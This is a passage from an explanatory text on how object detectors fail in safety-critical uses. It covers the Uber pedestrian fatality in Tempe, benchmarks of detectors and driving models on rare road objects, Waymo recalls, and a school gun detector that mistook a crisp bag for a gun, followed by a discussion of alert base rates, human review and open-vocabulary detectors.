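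Engineers can use the formula to estimate how incomplete their list of objects is, but not to predict which new objects will appear. It also gives a plastic bag the same weight as a child on a sledge.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

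The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and could have stopped in that distance with ordinary braking, at just under 2 m/s².

Uber's software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal based on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of continuing along that lane. "Other" objects got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. It predicted each object's path from its goal and its past positions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

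| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
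| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A single position does not show which way something is moving. If the woman walked at 1.4 m/s, two positions a second apart would have been 1.4 m apart, and a line through them would have led into the car's lane. Each time the software relabeled her, it dropped her earlier positions from the calculation and started again. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the left lane instead of across it.

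The software never labelled her "pedestrian", although that label might have helped. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software assigned such people no goal and could predict their path from their observed speed only while it continuously labelled them "pedestrian".

Rarity explains little of this omission. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for this with moving dummies. Its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. A person pushing a bicycle is less common, but the engineers could easily have listed both situations in advance.

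The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 22 m away. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could not exceed 7 m/s², and its rate of increase was also limited. The software calculated that it could not stop in time, so it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

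By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The earlier errors in predicting her path mattered more, because 2.6 seconds before impact the car had about 50 m left and could have stopped by braking at 4 m/s².

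### The person behind the wheel

Uber relied on the operator to cover the software's known weaknesses. She began looking down towards the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Excluding stops, she had spent 34% of her driving time on public roads that evening looking there, and her account was streaming a television show to her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that point.

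A few nights later, police drove the same SUV slowly towards an officer who was dressed like the victim and held a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 194 m away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. People who monitor a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, then gave both jobs to one person and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB said Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests also contributed, as did the woman's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

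After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 labelled the woman "pedestrian" 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

### Detectors tested on rare road objects

Uber's system detected the woman but did not label her consistently. With rarer objects, a detector may draw no box at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured this in *CODA*, using 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE. Each scene contained at least one object that was in the car's way or about to be, and either belonged to an uncommon class or was an unusual example of a common one. CODA has 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, including dogs and pushchairs. Traffic cones, barriers and similar objects make up the majority, and some classes have only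 a few examples.

The ONCE collection has about a million scenes, too many to check by hand, so Li and colleagues wrote a program to narrow them down. It removed the lidar points on the ground, grouped the remaining points into objects and drew a box around each one in the camera image. It then deleted the boxes around background such as buildings and plants, and around objects that an existing detector recognised as common. This left about a tenth of the scenes, from which people chose 1,057.

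That figure doesn't measure how often rare objects appear on the road, because the program could miss some of them. The Good-Turing estimate would not work on this collection either, because the objects are not a random sample and annotators put the ones they could not name into a single "misc" class.

The main measure was recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It ignored labels, so a box labeled "pedestrian" around a dog counted as detecting the dog. Some of the detectors were trained on BDD100K and others on SODA10M, both driving datasets.

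| Detector | Training images | Recall on its usual test (%) | Recall on CODA (%) | Recall on CODA at an IoU of 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 40.7 | 10.7 | 19.2 |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | 42.3 | 9.0 | 22.2 |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 16.4 |

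The best result, 12.8%, looks low partly because the average includes very strict requirements for box position. But even at the usual IoU requirement of 0.5, the best detector missed three-quarters of the objects. RetinaNet leads partly because it draws many boxes. When Li and colleagues counted only ten boxes per image, its lead over Faster R-CNN, with both trained on SODA10M, fell from 5.1 points to 0.5.

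More than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that SODA10M does not list, so detectors trained on it had learned to treat them as background. Detectors trained on BDD100K, which has more classes, generally found more of the objects, so a longer class list seems to help. ORE, a detector that Joseph and colleagues designed to label unknown objects, found slightly more than an ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on the same images. However, ORE also used extra labelled images, and its recall on common classes was 18.5%, compared with 23.9% for the Faster R-CNN.

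CODA is also harder than a random sample of rare objects would be, because most of its scenes passed through a filter that removed objects another detector had recognised. The best recall fell from 12.8% to 10.2% on the scenes from ONCE alone. All these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current detectors.

### Driving models in altered scenes

A missed object in a photograph does not necessarily lead to a crash. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whole driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair have the same roads and traffic, but one has a standard CARLA situation and the other has a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a wall across the road.

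Seven driving models completed an average of 63% of the standard routes successfully and 48% of the altered ones. This is a fall of 15 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is the average of the models' relative falls, which use the formula that *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on driving models, also gives:

relative change = 100 × (success on altered routes − success on standard routes) / success on standard routes

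For example, a model called SimLingo fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 points or 30.6%.

Success depended heavily on what had changed. The table scores particular situations from 0 to 100, combining the success rate with a driving score that deducts points for infractions.

| Change | Model | Standard route | Altered route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall across the road | The four strongest models | about 100 | 0 |
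| Roadworks without traffic cones | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33.2 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | SimLingo | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| People walking along the lane | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |

In four of the five wall tests, the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. SimLingo adjusted its steering to the road in the picture and even identified a car there. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although it has lidar, which measures the distance to a painted wall as easily as to a plain one.

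PlanT 2.0 has no detector. The simulator gives it the true position of every object, so it cannot overlook any, yet its success rate fell more than any other model's. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that it had learned to change lanes in response to traffic cones rather than to whatever blocked the road. In one example from the tests where lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed, so better detection would not have prevented that failure either.

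Animals caused less trouble than walls did. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by an average of 7.2% in the group of tests that includes animals. Two of these models were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often mislabelled or ignored. One of the two, HiP-AD, tended to label animals with long, human-like legs "pedestrian" and drew the box around the legs. The wrong label could still make the car stop, as with the horse in the road.

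The altered routes could be completed: a program that follows fixed rules and receives perfect information finished 95.3% of them, compared with 97.0% of the standard ones. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. The models are also research systems, not the software of commercial driverless taxis.

### Waymo's recalls

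Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in ten large US cities, has reported several defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These reports help distinguish failures to detect something from failures to act on a detection.

The recall of December 2025 clearly concerned how the cars acted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in the arm. The cars must have recognised the bus or its signals in some form, or they would not have stopped.

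In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after "detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". This is also mainly a failure to act, although "potentially" suggests that the software had not determined how serious the flood was, and judging water's depth is harder than detecting it.

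A Waymo recall in June 2026 may have involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, "and/or" because they failed to recognise the zone. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars had passed ramp closure signs. The defect description does not specify how many incidents were due to each cause.

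Waymo issued an earlier recall in May 2025, covering 1,212 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) links that recall to minor crashes with obstacles in the road. It is harder to classify because the cars may have missed the obstacles, or detected them and misjudged the gap.

### Crash rates across the fleet

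Despite these defects, Waymo compares well with human drivers in the available fleet figures. The Los Angeles Times reports that over 170 million miles without a human driver, Waymo was "13 times safer" than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If this means one-thirteenth as many such crashes per mile, it is a reduction of about 92%.

Waymo collected the data itself. The comparison also depends on which crashes count and on whether the human drivers used similar roads in similar weather. The distance, 170 million miles, is still too short to compare deaths reliably. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about two over that distance on average.

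A self-driving car can have a low crash rate despite a serious defect, such as handling flooded freeways or closed ramps badly, because these situations make up a tiny share of all miles. But the cars share their software, so a storm could trigger the same fault in thousands of them on the same day, whereas human drivers would make different decisions from one another.

### How a car survives detector errors

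An object that one sensor misses may still show up on another. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one object in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object once in 10,000 cases. If both systems miss one object in 1,000 for a shared reason, such as thick fog, the rate of joint misses rises to about 11 in 10,000.

Lidar is especially useful for unknown objects because software can use it to find something solid in the road without identifying it. Li and colleagues tested their lidar-based program on the part of CODA that comes from KITTI, which people had selected without the program's help. At an IoU of 0.5, the program found 44.9% of large objects and 23.8% of medium-sized ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.7% for Faster R-CNN. But lidar does not help if the driving software doesn't use its data. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ drew no box around obstacles that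 were plainly visible in its lidar measurements. The methods described earlier for flagging unfamiliar objects can also prompt a car to slow down, but only if the detector has drawn a box around them.

Driving more slowly gives the car more time to correct an error. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², a car needs 29 m to stop from 45 mph, but only 9 m from 25 mph. Uber limited its cars to 25 mph when it resumed testing after the Tempe crash. Companies can also avoid situations that their software handles badly. Before it had a permanent fix for the flooding defect, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Waymo also stopped using freeways while it worked on the construction-zone problem.

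Low speed also matters when no sensor could have detected the danger earlier. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation. According to Waymo's statement in Motor1, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. At 6 mph, a car has about one-eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph.

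A separate braking system can slow the car if the main software fails. The Volvo in Tempe had one, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Braking began only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but in the 17 simulations without a collision, the car slowed enough to give her time to walk clear.

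This simulation probably shows the system at its best, because Volvo tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to brake for pedestrians.

Uber later changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so both systems could run together. It also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. False alarms might be more common at higher speeds, because the car has to react to objects farther away, where detections are less certain.

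A car that stops safely can still have a fault in its main driving network. Researchers from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which can reveal such faults (MIT News, September 2026). As the car drives, CW-Net translates the driving network's internal signals into concepts people can read, such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" or "Close to Cyclist". According to Motional, the car's final decisions depend only on these concepts, so the explanations are not guesses made afterwards.

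The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes a test in which the car stopped even though the network's signal for a cyclist was weak. A separate safety system may have caused the stop. The stop alone would have given an observer reason to trust the network more, but one who also saw the weak signal would have known to be ready to brake for the next cyclist.

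## A school gun detector and the people who read its alerts

Unlike driverless cars, many security systems send a detector's output to people first, so that someone can catch a mistake before the police arrive. On 20 October 2025, a detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert that a student had a gun. Reviewers dismissed the alert within about two minutes. Police officers still came, pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating a bag of Doritos, and handcuffed him.

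The alert came from Gun Detect, a program made by the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that detections above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can forward them to the school district. The district then decides whether to call the police. Baltimore County introduced the program in 2023 and had it running in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024.

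### From the alert to the handcuffs

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, which summarises a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
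| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The first officer therefore arrived 17 minutes after the reviewers cancelled the alert. The students allege that at least six police cars came and that officers handcuffed all four of them. No court has ruled on these claims.

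CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says the alert was cancelled after the search, which contradicts both the district and the students. The mistake may come from the principal's letter to parents, which appears in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'*. She wrote that the safety department had cancelled the alert "after confirming there was no weapon". The department confirmed this by looking at the images, but a reader could think it had waited for the search.

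### What made a bag of crisps look like a gun

Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blames the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the blue crisp bag itself, The Banner reports. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. He told a television station that he had "two hands and one finger out", as quoted in The Independent's *Cops handcuff student after AI tool mistook his bag of Doritos*.

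Both explanations include the way Allen held the bag. Matthews also lists the object's reflective surface among the inspector general's findings. A detector gives a box one score, without reasons, and a box around a small object in someone's hand also contains the fingers. If most guns in the training photographs were in people's hands, a gripping hand would raise the "gun" score, much as a nearby hand led one of the detectors described earlier to label a plant "cup". Omnilert may also have designed the software to use posture. In a press release, the company advertised that it recognises "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence" as well as the gun.

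Omnilert could test the two explanations by running the software on the image again, once with the bag blacked out and once with the hand blacked out. If the score stayed high with only the hand visible, the inspector general's explanation would be right. Outsiders cannot run this test because the company, citing its privacy policy, has declined to release the image.

People who saw the image disagreed about it too. Mitchell said that most people would think it showed a gun, even knowing that it didn't. The police showed it to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. The students allege that the three officials who cancelled the alert also recognised the bag.

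The inspector general also looked into complaints that the software targets students of colour and found no bias, on the grounds that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, does not accept this finding. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if low contrast between an object and a hand makes the object's outline harder to detect. To rule this out, investigators would have to compare false alerts across groups, allowing for how often each group appears on camera.

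### How the principal could miss the cancellation

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the district's safety department was supposed to validate or cancel it. The district sends alerts to principals "for awareness purposes".

The principal received her alert as a text message with a link to a video. She opened the link, paused the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a separate text message. According to The Banner, the inspector general concluded that someone who enlarges the picture on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

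On a phone, a full-screen video hides the list of messages, and zooming in on the hand also pushes any text around the picture out of view. If cancelling the alert doesn't change the picture, someone who opens it at 7:15 sees exactly what the reviewers saw at 7:05.

This explanation is most plausible if the cancellation arrived while the principal was already looking at the video. The students allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. If so, the cancellation was probably already on her phone, and she opened the older message without reading the newer one. Their lawyer, Lon Engel, claims that she overrode the cancellation. The district says she did not know about it.

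The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The office also asked the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts and to train staff and police twice a year. School officials said administrators had received training before the system went live but had no attendance records to show it.

### Why nearly all the alerts are false

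Guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts. As an illustration, suppose that each of the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's count causes one false alert every 1,000 days:

false alerts per year = 9,500 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 3,470

If one real gun appears in front of a camera that year and the software detects it, about 1 in 3,470 alerts would be real. With the district's own figure of 7,000 cameras, the share would be about 1 in 2,560.

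One false alert per camera in 1,000 days is a very low error rate. At 15 frames per second, a speed Omnilert quotes for its software, a camera produces about 1.3 million images a day, so the software would make one such mistake in 1.3 billion images. If Omnilert cut that error rate to a tenth, the district would still get 347 false alerts for each real gun.

Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required it to notify the police. So out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required it to notify the police.

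Some accounts, including The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, turn this into a false-positive rate of 99%. That goes too far, because some of the alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether "gun" is a wrong label for a replica pistol depends on what the user wants to find, as it does with "car" for a toy car. The share of alerts with a real gun could also be well below 1%, because a call to the police does not show that the gun was real.

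Engel claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he means alerts that reached the district, this is 4,380 a year, or one per camera every 790 days, which is close to the rate in the illustration. The software would then flag about 300 objects a day before Omnilert's staff filtered them.

The students also allege that the software gave the Kenwood detection a 90% probability of being a gun. Such a score can be correct on test images and still mean very little in a school. The calculation uses odds, as with the giant toothbrush:

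final odds = odds before seeing the object × strength of the evidence

Suppose Omnilert had calibrated its scores on a collection in which half of the gun-like objects were guns. The odds that an object is a gun are then 1 to 1 before the detector scores it, and a score of 0.9 multiplies them by 9, to 9 to 1. If only one in 10,000 gun-like objects in a school is a gun, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same picture with the same score raises them only to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

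### Moving the threshold

The district could get fewer false alerts if Omnilert raised the score threshold, but the software would then miss more guns. In this invented example, a gun comes into view of the cameras ten times a year.

| Threshold | False alerts per year | Guns caught | Guns missed | Alerts per gun caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12,000 | 9 | 1 | 1,334 |
| 0.70 | 3,470 | 8 | 2 | 435 |
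| 0.90 | 700 | 5 | 5 | 141 |
| 0.97 | 100 | 2 | 8 | 51 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes 2,770 false alerts a year but misses three more guns. If reviewers spend two minutes on each alert, they save 92 hours, or about 31 hours for each extra gun missed. Few schools would accept that trade. But if one false alert in 1,000 sends armed officers to confront a student, the higher threshold also prevents about three such confrontations a year, any of which could end in a death. The less reliably people stop false alerts, therefore, the more reason a district has to raise the threshold.

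If the Kenwood detection did score 0.90, only a threshold above that would have kept it from the reviewers.

### A gun the software allegedly missed, and another false alarm

In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. In May 2026, a student he injured sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit the software. No court has ruled on this case either.

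The formula for toy cars also shows the effect of distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a handgun 18 cm long spans 36 pixels at 5 m and 9 pixels at 20 m, and the hand holding it covers part of that. Lowering the threshold does not help if the detector never formed a candidate box around the gun, or if the gun is in a pocket or a bag.

The inspector general's percentages don't show how often the software misses a gun, because they cover only alerts. Even if the software had missed every gun its cameras recorded in Baltimore County, 96% of the objects it flagged could still have been harmless.

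In November 2025, the month after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025), citing a local television station, reports that students had to move while officers searched the premises at around 5 p.m. The officers found no weapon. The AI Incident Database's entry on Kenwood, *Incident 1250*, refers to Parkville as a separate incident.

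### What the recipients were told

The information about the suspected gun changed as people at Kenwood passed it on.

| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | An image of what seemed to be a gun, which the software had allegedly scored at 90% |
| School and police recipients | The image, a short video and the camera's location |
| Resource officer | The principal's report and, the students allege, a screenshot |
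| Officers sent to the school | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The software had found a possible gun, but by the last step, the report described a person with a weapon and didn't mention any uncertainty. The students allege that the responding officers also had the picture but did not look at it before they drew their guns.

The news accounts do not make clear whether the principal saw the 90% score. If she did, she could reasonably have thought that nine such alerts in ten were real, although fewer than one in 100 had required the police. Either way, she had an alert that Omnilert's staff had, in Mitchell's word, "verified". The staff had checked only that the picture looked enough like a gun for the district to examine, but a recipient could easily take "verified" to mean that they had confirmed a gun.

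Omnilert could include the district's record in the message, for example "fewer than 1 in 100 alerts from these cameras has required the police". This would have given the principal a reason to check with the safety office first. But it could also lead staff to dismiss the rare real alert.

The close-up of the suspected weapon has a similar drawback. It makes a small object easier to see but cuts out its surroundings, such as a group of friends eating snacks on a bench. The experiments on context showed that people need those surroundings most when the object is small.

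### How well people check a detector's work

People are sometimes good at rejecting a detector's mistakes, as the viewers in Eckstein's experiment were with Faster R-CNN's. But those mistakes involved objects that were obviously the wrong size, whereas a folded crisp bag can be about as big as a small pistol.

How a system draws its boxes can also affect what people accept. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error*, with more than 70 people and photographs from COCO. They made some boxes too small and others too large, but gave both the same IoU, the measure of overlap with the correct box. At an IoU of 0.5, for example, the small box has half the area of the correct one and the large box has twice the area.

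People preferred the large boxes at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.9 the difference was hard to see, and many had no preference. When shown one box at a time, most accepted the large ones even at an IoU of 0.3, where the box has more than three times the correct area and would count as an error in a standard test. They reliably accepted small boxes only at 0.7 and above, or at 0.5 around large objects. In a separate test with shifted boxes, they were more willing to accept a box that covered the front of an object than one that covered the back.

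A reviewer would therefore probably not think a generous box around a student's hand was badly placed. The experiment provides weaker evidence about wrong labels, because participants knew from the question which object they were looking at, and that object was always there. The participants were also members of research groups and their peers, who had nothing at stake. A closer test would show safety staff the same school images with a 90% score, with the district's record of past alerts, or with neither. It would count the false alerts they acted on and the real guns they dismissed.

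Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. They can accept the machine's output without enough checking (over-reliance), as the safety driver in Tempe did when she stopped watching the road. They can also respond less and less to alarms because so many need no action (alarm fatigue).

A school in Uvalde, Texas, had the second problem when a gunman killed 21 people there on 24 May 2022. *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022) describes the findings of an investigative report on the shooting. The school used Raptor, a system that sends staff messages about police activity on or near the campus. Frequent messages had made staff less sensitive to them, and poor Wi-Fi also weakened the system. The district had introduced Raptor only that February, so staff lost this sensitivity in less than four months. Raptor is not a gun detector, and we cannot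 tell from this case how much of the delay came from alert fatigue and how much from the Wi-Fi.

In Baltimore County the two risks probably fall on different people. If 12 alerts a day are spread evenly over 165 schools, a principal sees about one every two weeks, while the central safety office sees all 12. Fatigue is therefore more likely in the central office, and principals get little practice at recognising false alerts. The central office judged the Kenwood alert correctly.

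### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert and the school district both defended the system after the incident. Myriam Rogers, then superintendent, said it had done its job by signalling an alert for people to check. Responding to the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students for what happened to them. But it told WMAR-2 News that it builds the software to send "anything that could be a firearm" to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

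Much of this defence is sound. When guns are rare and missing one can get people killed, a useful detector has to flag many harmless objects for review. The reviewers at Kenwood reached the right answer quickly. If everyone else had waited for their decision, Allen would never have known about the alert.

If sending a false alert for review counts as success, no number of false alerts can show that the software is failing. But Omnilert has also made a claim about accuracy. The New Republic reports that the company has said its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and other everyday objects to reduce false positives. Only error rates can support that claim. The district and the police told Julian Jones, a county councilman, about cases in which the system had helped prevent harm, but his public statement doesn't give enough detail to weigh them against the false alarms.

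The alert also went to people with different jobs at the same time, although the defence describes human review as a single step. Omnilert's reviewers had already looked at the image and passed it on. If the three officials who cancelled the alert were among its 15 recipients, the other 12 received a picture of an apparent gun but had no authority to act on it alone. With 3,470 alerts a year and 12 such recipients for each, there are about 41,600 chances a year for someone to act on a cancelled alert. Even if someone does so only once in 40,000 chances, armed officers will respond to a harmless object about once a year.

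According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general concluded that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, which could create dangerous situations. The district has since retrained administrators and its police partners, and it now expects principals with concerns to contact a senior district official directly.

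The district could also withhold alerts from principals until the safety staff have validated them. The principal at Kenwood would then have received nothing. In a real attack, however, she would learn about the gun a minute or two later and lose time she might have used to lock doors. Omnilert could avoid most of that delay by sending the alert at once and replacing the picture with a cancellation notice as soon as reviewers reject it. Anyone who opened the link at 7:15 would have seen the notice instead of the hand.

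## Detectors trained on web-scale images and text

Most of the detectors described so far learned from a fixed list of 80 classes or fewer. If a detector labels a zebra "horse" because zebras are not on its list, training on many more kinds of object should remove the mistake. Newer detectors are trained much more broadly. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta whose training images are labelled with 4 million different phrases. Models like this handle some unusual inputs much better than older detectors do, but they still make confident mistakes.

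### From a class list to a text prompt

The user of an open-vocabulary detector types a phrase such as "toy car", and a text network turns it into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. An image network produces a vector for each candidate region. Developers train the networks on images paired with text to give a region and a phrase that describes it vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying the two vectors' corresponding numbers and adding the products gives their similarity, which is 1 if both vectors have length 1 and point the same way.

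Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for "looks like a car" and one for "looks like a toy". The phrase "car" is (1, 0), "toy car" is (0.7, 0.7), a real car is (1, 0) and a toy on a desk is (0.8, 0.6). With invented constants, the sigmoid turns similarity into a score:

score = sigmoid(20 × similarity − 14)

| Region | Similarity to "car" | Score for "car" | Similarity to "toy car" | Score for "toy car" |
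|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Toy on a desk | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

A user who enters both phrases can separate the toy from the real car by keeping the higher-scoring phrase for each region. If the user enters only "car", the detector still returns the toy, with a score of 0.88.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary version of YOLO, combines text and image features at several levels before comparing them. Grounding DINO also uses the text to choose which image features to build boxes from, so the prompt can affect which objects it finds as well as how it labels them.

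Open-vocabulary detectors are harder to train to reject a phrase than detectors with a fixed list of categories. *Discriminative Learning of Open-Vocabulary Object Retrieval and Localization by Negative Phrase Augmentation* (2017) points out that a region labelled "man" also shows a person, even if no annotator wrote "person", so a missing label doesn't prove that a phrase is wrong. The paper therefore uses categories that exclude each other, such as treating a dog as a counterexample for "cat". Whether a toy car is a counterexample for "car" depends on whether the labelling rule counts toys as cars.

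Someone also has to think of the right phrases to enter, and an engineer who doesn't anticipate that a crisp packet could set off a gun alarm will not enter "crisp packet". Even a well-chosen list may not help much, since Liu and colleagues found little benefit from adding the names of 50 confusing categories. A detector can also return a box when prompted for an object that is not in the image, as Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro did for 44.9% of the absent objects in ORIC.

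The wording of a text prompt can also cause detection errors. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) describes detectors that respond to single words in a long description. When a product description contained the word "text", a detector drew small boxes around the printing on the packets. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) states that text prompts work poorly for rare objects with few captioned pictures, and for things that look alike and are hard to tell apart in words, such as some dogs and muffins.

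### Unusual versions of familiar objects

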